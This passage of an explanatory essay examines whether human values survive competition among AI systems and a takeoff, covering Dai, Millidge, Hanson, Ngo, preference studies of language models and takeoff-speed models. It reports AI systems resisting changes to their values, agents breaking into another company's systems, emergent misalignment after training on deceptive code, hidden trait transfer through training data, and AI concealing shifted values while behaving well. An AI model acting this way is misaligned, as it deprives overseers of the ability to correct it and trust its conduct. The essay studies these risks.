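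It is fair to criticize the scenarios for containing so little conflict. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance could also make matters worse. If one country restricts AI after a public revolt and its rivals don't, it will be in the same position as the country with the local tax.

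## Which human values might survive without deliberate protection?

Competition could strip away many human values, but it also helped produce them. Nobody designed affection or curiosity. If the conditions that gave rise to a value continue to hold, the value might persist, or reappear in new minds, even if nobody protects it.

In a 2009 comment on Yudkowsky's essay about fragility, Wei Dai listed human values, sorted by the conditions likely to produce them. In the fifth row, "wirehead" means to stimulate one's own reward system directly instead of doing the things that normally activate it.

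| Source of the values | Dai's examples |
|---|---|
| Being any intelligent being or optimization process | Power, resources |
| Having roughly human-level brain power | Boredom, knowledge |
| Evolving under competition | Reproduction, survival, family, clan and tribe |
| Evolving under competition, unable to copy one's mind | Individual identity, fear of personal death |
| Evolving under competition, unable to wirehead | Pain, pleasure |
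| Reproducing sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Reproducing sexually and being intelligent | Music, art, literature, humor |
| Being intelligent but unable to prove one's beliefs directly | Honesty, reputation, piety |
| Quirks of the environment | Salt, sugar |
| Random drift and co-evolution in genes and culture | Mozart, Britney Spears, female breasts, devotion to specific religions |

Dai thinks that if a fast takeoff produces a singleton, only the values in the top row are likely to survive without special effort. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. He expects many of the other values to survive naturally in other kinds of future.

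How many values survive depends on who is competing. Competing AI systems could meet the conditions in the top three rows. But software can copy itself, might be able to alter its own reward signal, and doesn't reproduce sexually. It might also be able to prove what it believes by letting others inspect its code. A world of competing AI systems would therefore lack most of the conditions that produced the fear of death, pleasure, music and honesty. People could still build a love of music into an AI, but that would be deliberate protection.

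Not everything on the list is worth keeping. Dai considers the taste for salt and sugar an accident of history and says he would happily swap it for something more exotic. Another reader pointed out that hostility to outsiders also evolved, and that many people would like to be rid of it.

Dai later replied to his own comment that it had missed Yudkowsky's main point. If losing one critical value can ruin the future, the survival of many others doesn't help much. Dai conceded that he hadn't addressed whether human values include a critical one, but he didn't claim that they do. The row for pain and pleasure gives a possible example. If competing AI systems had no feelings, they might keep knowledge, survival and loyalty to their kin with nobody to enjoy any of it.

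### Would competition keep minds from settling into a rut?

The reader who argued that fragility applies in full only to a hard takeoff based the argument on boredom. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines someone claiming that boredom must be universal, because minds that tolerate repetition would die out. He answers that most agents would explore only as long as exploring was useful to them. The reader accepts that a mind without rivals could lose its dislike of repetition. But this doesn't show that such a mind could beat rivals that kept exploring, and the reader suspects Yudkowsky ignored the problem because he was picturing an AI with no rivals.

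The reader's evidence about boredom comes from animals. Spiders, sea urchins, most fish and perhaps alligators seem content to do very little, while parrots, dogs, cats and people suffer when they have nothing new to do. The contented animals tend to be small, with small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow range of living conditions. Such species can adapt mainly through natural selection. An animal that lives a long time in changing conditions has to learn, and boredom pushes it to do so.

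The reader also claims that no line of animals loses intelligence after evolving it. If competition continues, intelligent minds will therefore keep changing the world, and only minds that adapt quickly will stay powerful. These minds will need to keep learning, so they will need boredom. The reader concludes that people could stop worrying about a world run by paperclip makers if they kept competition going.

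The biology is questionable. Some tiny parasites related to jellyfish have lost their nervous systems, and octopuses explore and play even though they live only a few years and lay thousands of eggs. The reader also admits relying mostly on inactivity to identify animals that don't get bored. Still, changing conditions plausibly favor learning.

A more serious problem is that a paperclip maximizer could learn as well as its rivals. Competition eliminates agents that adapt badly, whatever they want. A patient paperclip maximizer could compete now and make paperclips later, just as an agent that cares about human values could postpone making art.

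The reader then compares two sets of value systems. The first contains those of minds that could evolve in competition and come to dominate humanity. The second contains those that might result from listing human values, writing them into an AI that runs on symbolic logic, and preventing any further change. The reader estimates that the proportion of value systems people today would not find repugnant is much larger in the first set than in the second. If so, it would be better to study how evolution produced curiosity and affection, and to keep the future within the conditions that produced them, than to write a list of values.

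That may be true of hand-written lists, but an AI that learned human values from people would belong to neither set. The fractions also predict the outcome poorly unless it resembles a random draw, and developers who aim for a rare outcome may well reach it.

### Exploring a world that keeps changing

The diner with 20 restaurants could settle on a favorite because the restaurants never changed. In the standard mathematical version of her problem, the number of times a good learner experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of dinners. For example, if she experiments at 138 of her first 1,000 dinners, she experiments at about 276 of her first million, so the share falls from 14% to 0.03%.

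Now suppose that restaurants keep improving to win customers, so that occasionally, at random, another one becomes better than her favorite. She can find out only by trying the others again, and a round of checks is as bad for her as eating at an outdated favorite for ten nights. The table shows how often she should check. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Average time before another restaurant overtakes her favorite | Best time between rounds of checks |
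|---|---|
| Never happens | No further checks |
| 500 nights | 107 nights |
| 50 nights | 41 nights |
| 20 nights | 34 nights |
| 9 nights | No further checks |

A good learner has to keep exploring when rivals keep changing the options, which supports the reader's argument up to a point. But very rapid change can make exploring pointless. In the last row, a round of checks takes ten nights and leads to only nine good ones on average. Even at the best rate of change for exploration, the learner goes back to the same restaurant for more than a month at a time. She also explores only to get better dinners, and would stop if the other restaurants stopped improving.

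Another reader thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to treat boredom as unique to humans. According to this reader, fruit flies and coast guards both search using Lévy flights, patterns of mostly short moves with an occasional long one, because this is the most efficient method. Human boredom would then be a rough version of the best way to explore, and a superintelligence would have a better version. But that version might feel much less like boredom to a person, because it would stop exploring as soon as that was no longer useful.

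Games also provide some evidence that variety shrinks as players approach perfection. Average chess players use many different strategies, but when computers solve certain endgames completely, the perfect moves often follow no plan that a person can recognize. The video game *Elden Ring* offers skilled players many hours of challenges, but someone finished it in under seven minutes, largely by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. The real world is far less limited than a game, so its supply of useful discoveries might last much longer, though nobody knows whether it would last forever.

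Competition has produced a love of novelty for its own sake at least once, in human ancestors. An animal that can't understand why exploring is useful can still evolve a feeling that makes it explore. A mutation that keeps an animal exploring may also be simpler than one that makes it stop at the right moment. Something similar could happen to an AI if trial and error shaped its motives before it could plan.

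A capable planner can work out when exploring is worthwhile without loving novelty. An agent that explores beyond that point loses a little each time, like the caring agents in the selection example. An AI that already loved novelty might protect that love as one of its goals, but it would be at a disadvantage under continued competition. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve exploration than to preserve the value people place on new experiences.

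### Guesses about aliens and badly built AI

A comment below Yudkowsky's essay, almost certainly his own, also gives rough estimates of how likely other minds are to share some human traits. The estimated chance that an evolved alien species has something like pleasure and pain is high, because learning from reward would evolve more easily than planning. The chance is medium for a humanlike desire for a steady trickle of novelty and low for a sense of humor.

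For a paperclip maximizer that emerged from self-improving code or was built by careless programmers, the same estimates are medium for pleasure and pain, and low for boredom and humor. Suppose, for illustration, that high means 80%, medium 50% and low 10%, and that the traits are independent. An evolved alien then has a 40% chance of both feeling pleasure and getting bored, while the AI has a 5% chance. Adding humor lowers the chance of having all three traits to 4% for the alien and 0.5% for the AI.

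Another reader complained that Yudkowsky's estimates came with few reasons, and asked why humor should matter to whether a civilization is interesting. The estimates also conflict with Dai's list, which treats boredom as likely for any mind with roughly human-level brain power. Still, Yudkowsky seems to have partly agreed with his critic, since he expected evolution to produce recognizable minds more often than careless programming would. But he was comparing evolution with design, and a slow takeoff would turn designed minds into evolved ones only to the extent that selection among AI systems reshaped what they wanted.

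A later essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, is more hopeful about evolved minds. Its guess is that meeting aliens would probably improve the future by human standards, even though people would then control less of the universe. A commenter replied that people who wanted such company could simulate evolution and befriend the civilizations that emerged. Both views suggest that people could benefit from living alongside evolved minds, which is different from having to compete with them for everything.

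### When does competition produce values like ours?

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a talk at a workshop in San Diego on what might happen to human values in a world of trillions of competing AI systems. He questioned the usual fear that they would all turn into identical maximizers of resources, pointing out that plankton have competed fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without any one species replacing the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything, and when one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it.

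Plankton are varied, but as he says, they don't really have values. His argument about values is that cooperation is itself a strong way to compete, because a group that works together can beat people who fight one another. Evolution favored affection and friendship because they help people cooperate. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes it harder for anyone to become too powerful. Societies then developed ideas such as duty and justice from these drives and taught them to each new generation. He expects this to happen only under certain conditions, and AI systems might fail to meet several of them:

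- Many agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them. One AI might instead get too far ahead.
- Agents gain by dealing with one another. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers would have less to trade than two people with many interests.
- Agents are able to cheat and have to guard against it. If AI systems could read one another's minds, they might have no use for many of the values that help people do this.
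- Agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. AI systems might do this better than people.
- Agents can communicate well enough to reach agreements. AI systems might do this so well that they merge, leaving no separate agents to cooperate.
- Agents can't afford to calculate the best move every time, so they follow rules such as "don't steal." A powerful enough AI could work out exactly when stealing would pay.

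A simple game shows why repeated meetings and equal power matter. Suppose two agents each gain 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gains 5. If an agent that has been a victim of cheating never cooperates again, cheating brings 5 once and 1 at every later meeting. Cooperation is then at least as profitable whenever the chance of another meeting is 50% or more. Now suppose one agent is so strong that it can take 4 each time, even after the other refuses to cooperate. Cheating pays for the stronger agent no matter how often they meet. (All the payoffs are illustrative.)

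A fast takeoff that put one AI far ahead would remove the balance of power almost immediately. In a slow takeoff, AI systems might stay evenly matched while people fell far behind. The AI systems would then have good reasons to cooperate with one another but little reason to include people. Several readers of the talk raised this problem. One said that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. Another noted that corporations have reputations and make agreements, but a world with only corporations would be dead.

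Readers also objected that cooperation isn't the same as friendship. An AI that cooperates only because it benefits could drop its allies if circumstances changed, as easily as a person switches to a better appointment calendar after five years with the old one. In the game above, it would drop them once the chance of another meeting fell below 50%. A real friend wouldn't, and people who want friendship to exist in the distant future mean the kind that survives such a change.

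In reply, Millidge agrees that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, claiming only that it can, as it did in human evolution. He also accepts that future cooperation might not involve humans or match the values people now think of as good. Carlsmith takes a similar view of a world of "locust-like" competitors. Intelligence, consciousness or cooperation might survive there because they are useful, but competition could still remove most of what people care about.

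Millidge suggests that competing AI systems could also merge into larger and larger minds, perhaps until only one is left. He hopes that its values would have broad appeal, since each mind would want something in return for joining. One reader described the bargain as a weighted average. If a mind that wants staples has 1% of the bargaining power and joins one that wants paperclips, the merged mind cares 1% about staples. On those terms, people with nothing to offer would have no influence on its goals.

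### Should people try to stop their descendants' values from changing?

Hanson objects to what deliberately protecting human values could involve. His objection, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, is a reply to a book chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who fear machines that are more capable than people and don't share human values. Hanson quotes them but changes "machines" to "descendants", and says the worry hardly depends on whether those descendants are artificial.

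He argues that humanity's power has grown throughout history at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. People therefore live to see more change than their ancestors did, and older generations find more to dislike in the younger, more powerful ones. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

Takeoff speed is important in Hanson's account. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or about three times in an 80-year life. If it doubled every year, it would double 80 times in the same life. If, for illustration, values changed by a fixed amount with each doubling, they would change 25 times as much in one lifetime. Hanson would call this an extreme case of an old problem.

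Muehlhauser and Salamon want developers to slow down until they can build AI with stable, desirable goals. Hanson calls this approach "value totalitarianism" because he thinks it requires thorough control over everything that affects values. Either every team would have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would have to adopt them and then stop all the others. He doubts that this could work and distrusts the concentration of power it would require. He says people teach children values but are often revolted by the idea of indoctrinating them so thoroughly that they can't question what they learned. He still thinks the approach deserves consideration.

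The strongest objection to treating AI systems as our descendants is that they may not resemble children in the ways that matter. Children inherit much of their nature with their human bodies and brains, so parents and culture only have to influence the rest. Even generations that disagree bitterly all want food, company and affection. An AI has only the goals that its design and training give it, and these could include dismantling the Earth for computer parts. Calling AI systems descendants isn't enough reason to let them develop freely, because a computer virus could be called a descendant too.

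Developers also can't avoid influencing an AI's values. If they can build either a friendly AI or an unfriendly one, choosing the friendly one is no more brainwashing than choosing the unfriendly one. Hanson's comparison fits emulations much better, which are detailed copies of particular human brains. They would start with human values, and keeping them from changing their minds would look a lot like the indoctrination he describes.

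This answer doesn't remove his worry about power. A team can choose good values for its own AI without controlling anybody else, and it can leave that AI able to change its mind for good reasons. Preventing every other team from choosing badly takes much more control, and Carlsmith warns that restraining competition could lead to oppression or stagnation. How much control is needed depends on whether a few AI systems with bad values could overrun the rest. If the other systems could together hold them off, as Millidge expects when most AI systems are reasonably well aligned, nobody would need authority over every team.

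## Do today's AI systems hold human values, and does further training preserve them?

Whether well-aligned AI systems could hold off a few badly aligned ones depends partly on how many are well aligned. Tests of today's language models provide some evidence, but they examine three different things: whether a model can represent human values, whether those values guide its behavior, and whether they persist through further training and in the AI systems it helps build. Researchers know least about persistence, which matters most during a takeoff.

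### Have language models made values easier to specify?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, should make people more hopeful about alignment. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had treated "value identification" as a hard problem. Solving it required an explicit way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which people could then give an AI as its goal. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to moral questions and did what users meant instead of exactly what they said. He thought it could judge outcomes nearly as well as an average person.

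Barnett claimed that GPT-4 both understands human values and gives its judgments openly when someone asks. The openness matters because an AI's understanding would be no use to anyone if the AI lied or said nothing. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepted that getting an AI to pursue a goal is a separate problem from stating the goal.

People still argue about what the early authors claimed. Barnett quotes them at length to show that they expected both problems to be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building but doesn't specify that she should arrive unhurt. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." In a talk the next year, he compared AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. But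 MIRI's research agenda also said that an AI able to work out what people intended might not care. It gave the example of people who know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and use contraception anyway.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments easily. He says complexity matters because it makes what has to get into the AI's preferences larger and more intricate. He compares better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which don't reduce the main difficulty. Another critic noted that a program could phone a random person and ask what is good. That program would also be short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person on the phone would be slow and would know very little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

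Suppose training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the training data. As a model learns more about the world, it can describe every goal more briefly, including the wrong ones, so a wrong goal may remain simpler than human values. For example, human values might first take 500 bits to describe, while a rival goal that produces equally good behavior in training takes 480. In a better model, the figures might be 60 and 40 (all four are illustrative). The rival is still 20 bits shorter, and if each extra bit halves the odds, training is about a million times more likely to produce it. Nobody has measured this gap in a real model, and human values could turn out to have the shorter description.

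Barnett is right about the narrower point that nobody has to write human values down by hand any more. This weakens the premise that the first version of an AI's goals will be badly incomplete, although it doesn't make the values simple, since a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has plenty of room for complicated ones. Barnett guesses that MIRI's writers expected AI to understand language only just before it reached human-level ability, when it would be too late to help. In fact, developers have had years to ask language models what a proposed goal leaves out.

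It is less clear whether such judgments would be good enough for a superintelligence to optimize. Most of GPT-4's good answers concerned situations that people had written about. Goodhart's law applies to a judge too, and inconsistent judgments would give a powerful search more mistakes to exploit. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' numerical estimates of what a person wants could all come from one stable utility function measured in dollars. For example, a model that values one apartment at $1,500 a month for somebody and another at $1,200 should also estimate that $300 a month would compensate that person for getting the second instead of the first. The models' estimates don't fit together in this way. This is a fault in how the models represent preferences, and an AI that optimized such estimates might raise its score just by changing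 how it phrased the question.

### What do models say they prefer?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied language models' own preferences. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time. For each model, they then looked for a set of scores for the outcomes, called a utility function, that would reproduce its choices.

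Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x). It also has a variance σ²(x), because models don't always answer the same question the same way. The probability that a model picks x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

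Larger models' choices fitted such a function better. Models sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the largest models did this in fewer than 1% of triples. Larger models also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from much the same text. Some of the rankings were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models strongly opposed AI gaining power by force.

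Fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is a fairly easy test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder one, based on the principle that anyone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranked from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model passes for a given outcome and statement if it chooses each version at least as often as any worse one.

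| Model | Passes without reasoning first | Passes after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the six-step ladder counts as a failure. A model with an independent 5% chance of slipping at each step would pass only about 74% of the time. So the best score in the table is consistent with quite orderly preferences, while the worst implies a slip at about one step in five. Reasoning helped all three models, but size didn't reliably help. If more capable systems reason more, they may become more consistent, but three models from one company are a weak basis for a forecast.

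A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same kinds of choices both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the broad order of the models' values remained stable, but the finer rankings changed considerably. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. As an illustration, a shift of that size would change GPT-4o's figure of ten American lives to about 4 or about 25, though GPT-4o wasn't one of the five models tested.

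Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings of countries between settings most often, and the smallest model changed its rankings least. Readers of Mazeika and colleagues might expect the opposite, but the two results are compatible because a model can be very consistent within each setting and still differ between them. So a developer who checks a model's values in one setting learns less than it may seem about how the model would choose in another.

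All these experiments measure models' answers to hypothetical questions about what they would choose. Those answers are evidence about how models represent values, and perhaps about how models act, if the answers reflect something that also guides their work.

### Do models act on the values they express?

Ordinary conversations show more directly how an AI system behaves. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to do more than report facts. Another copy of Claude then labeled the values that appeared to influence the replies. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

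They found 3,307 different values, including filial piety and "healthy boundaries". Healthy boundaries came up especially often when people wanted advice about relationships. Every value on two standard lists of human values had some equivalent among them. The most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when people asked for things that break Anthropic's rules.

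The users' recorded values are more evenly spread, with authenticity the most common at 3.8%, but comparing them with Claude's is misleading. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues counted a user's value only if the user stated it outright. They counted Claude's values even when its replies only implied them. More than half of the conversations had no recorded human value.

The study is good evidence that Claude usually behaves decently when people ask it for help. It provides little evidence about what a far more powerful Claude would do, since hardly any of these conversations gave the model a chance to gain something at people's expense. The conversations also wouldn't reveal most of the human values a model lacked, because a model that placed no value on new experiences could still write a thorough and professional cover letter.

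Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences would motivate them to do better work. They first measured the preferences of seven models, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and the results predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Before each task, Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three AI judges compared each pair of outputs without knowing which version each came from.

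| What the first version had and the second didn't | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model preferred, instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| The words "world-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The top row is barely different from a coin toss, and the margin of error includes 50%. The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The models could do better work when told to, and the judges could tell the difference. The models weren't ignoring the promised outcomes either, since they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

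This result offers some reassurance about GPT-4o's exchange rates, because a model may rank lives by nationality in a questionnaire and never act on the ranking. It is also a reason to worry about relying on a model's good answers, because a model could state admirable preferences that don't motivate it. The result may not extend to more capable systems, because several of the seven models were small, and writing a slightly better essay is a poor test of motivation for a system that could pursue an outcome directly.

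A model that gives good answers in conversation can still behave badly during long tasks. During the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, although models of that kind can explain why breaking in is wrong. Barnett restated his argument a year after he first made it, saying that current models don't take instructions to rigid, literal extremes as the old thought experiments predicted. That was a fair description of chatbots, but it is less true of agents that work for hours toward a score.

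### Are models losing the variety in human values?

People value variety, and even a model with good values could erode it by giving everyone the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot. They had each of 25 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated a similarity score, which is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

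Jiang and colleagues found that when a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers were that time is a river. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

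Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score high even if their ideas differ. In their tests, between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Quite a few people might also choose a river if they had to write a metaphor about time in a hurry, but neither team collected answers from people, so we don't know how much of the sameness is peculiar to AI.

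Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request for metaphors for time with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers. Other answers described time as a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing only the prompt made the models' answers more diverse. The models therefore represent more variety than they usually express, so the lack of variety is mainly a problem with their behavior.

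Rare ideas could be lost if developers train new models on the answers of old ones. If an idea appears in one out of 1,000 answers, for example, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample that missed it might never produce it. Developers can avoid this by keeping human writing in the training data.

Scoring could also narrow the range of answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many answers, and found that AI judges matched human ratings less well when the people disagreed. Developers use such judges to train models. If a judge scores answers as though everyone had the same taste, training will push models toward that taste, and a more capable model would probably learn it more exactly.

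### Does further training preserve a model's values?

The values of today's models are not hard to change on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly with members based on American census data. The model's political bias shrank, including in situations the training hadn't covered. This is encouraging if the people doing the training want good values, but it also means a model's present values offer little protection against people who would train it to have bad ones.

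To test how models rate such changes, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked clearly, then described a future in which its ranking had reversed. The larger the model, the lower it rated futures that reversed its strongest preferences. This fits the argument that capable agents protect their goals. But the result concerns stated preferences, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives a reason to doubt that a model would act on them. Mazeika and colleagues also say their results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

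Training can also change a model's values unintentionally. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then sometimes praised tyranny or gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant would deceive its users, as well as how to write flawed code.

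This result concerns both how AI systems behave and whether that behavior lasts through further training. It matters for a takeoff because AI systems will go through a great deal of further training on narrow tasks. It is also somewhat encouraging. If one kind of bad behavior can spread to others, good behavior might spread too, and a change this broad is easier to notice than the absence of a single value.

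Subliminal learning is harder to notice. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls more, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models had started as copies of the same model, but generally not otherwise. Bad values could spread the same way, so a developer who uses one model to prepare training data for the next could pass on faults that no one would find by reading the data. Starting the next model from a different base model should help.

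Trhlik and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mostly changes a model's style and leaves much of what it learned earlier in place. The two kinds of finding are compatible, because a small change in which character a model plays could affect its behavior everywhere, so that it still knows what humans value but no longer acts on that knowledge.

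There is very little evidence about AI systems that train their own successors. In the closest case, the automated alignment study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on training examples for a more capable model. Nobody checked whether the less obvious parts of human values had been preserved, and one handover can't show whether errors would build up over 50 handovers, as they did in the copying example.

Agents that learn from their own experience are even harder to test. Developers can test a fixed model before release and expect it to stay the same. An agent that kept learning after release might pass every test in January and have different values by June, without anyone deciding to retrain it. Copies of the agent could also change in different ways, so testing one would reveal less about the others.

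### How might values become simpler?

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests one way that values could change as a mind grows more capable. The mind may come to see its old values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when they learned to treat Newton's laws as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians do it with morality. They start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, even where this conflicts with those intuitions.

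How far this goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep existing values and goals. Many people feel some pressure to make their moral views consistent, but hardly anyone tries to derive a taste for both olives and chocolate from a single principle.

Ngo expects early general-purpose AI to learn a mixture of values, some of which people approve of and some of which they reward by mistake. The mixture could then simplify in several ways:

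- An AI that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people.
- One that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to value power.
- One that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might come to value kindness toward all agents.

The last of these might be a good outcome, so simplification isn't always a loss. But many human values seem to be like the tastes for olives and chocolate, and an agent that wanted a tidy theory could easily drop them. An AI could start with a nearly complete set of human values and lose much of it by thinking carefully, even without copying errors or outside interference.

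Training can also narrow an AI's values. An AI that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money if money is the sole resource in all its later training tasks. Ngo thinks this narrowing could sometimes help. If an AI behaves well only as a means to some hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, further training might remove the goal and leave the good behavior.

He also gives reasons to doubt that simplification would go as far as paperclips. An AI that cared at all about its existing values would see paperclips as an alien goal and hesitate to adopt it. AI systems may also need simplicity less than people do, because they have more room to store complicated values. And a superintelligence would still think in terms of large things as well as small ones, so "human flourishing" might be almost as simple a goal for it as a pattern of molecules.

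No experiment has yet shown a model's values simplifying in this way. Mazeika and colleagues found more orderly preferences in larger models, and Ajayi and colleagues found them in models that reason, but preferences can be consistent without being simple. For example, giving each of 500 outcomes its own arbitrary score would still rank them consistently. To test Ngo's idea, researchers would have to check whether they can predict models' choices from fewer principles as the models become more capable, and which values drop out.

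Ngo warns that even in a slow takeoff, people may not notice an AI's values shifting. The AI could go on behaving well because good behavior was now useful to it, much as a politician may not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning the election.

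## How fast is the transition likely to be?

The faster AI improves after it reaches roughly human level, the less time people will have to notice a shift in its values or fix any other fault in them. Nobody can yet calculate how fast that improvement will be. Current models and measurements make a takeoff of several months to a few years look more likely than one of hours or decades, but a shortage of computing power could lengthen it and a new kind of AI could shorten it.

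In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the speed of an AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Difficulty also rises, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Progress speeds up only if effort rises faster than difficulty.

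### Effort and difficulty

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, quantify this idea with a model economists use for innovation. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort, A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort, so twice as many researchers make progress 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find, so each doubling of A makes progress 2^β times slower for a team of fixed size.

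Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

The table shows how long A takes to double ten times, which makes the software about 1,000 times as good. The first doubling takes 4 months and β is 0.5 (both numbers are illustrative).

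| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 7.5 months | 56 months |

All three cases take years, even the one where progress speeds up. The value of r shows whether progress accelerates, but a takeoff's length also depends on how fast progress is at the start. Full automation could raise that starting speed abruptly. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one such company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

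If automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight in the example, ten doublings would take about 7.5 months with r at 1.2 and about 22 months with r at 0.8. Since 22 months is shorter than the 30 months in the top row, a large enough jump at the start could matter more than whether progress accelerates afterwards.

### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought modeled a takeoff of this kind in 2025 and presented the results in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2, and included a jump in speed at the start. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. In a comment on the post, one of them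 (apparently Davidson) accepted that they had understated the uncertainty about how far software can improve. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic outcomes.

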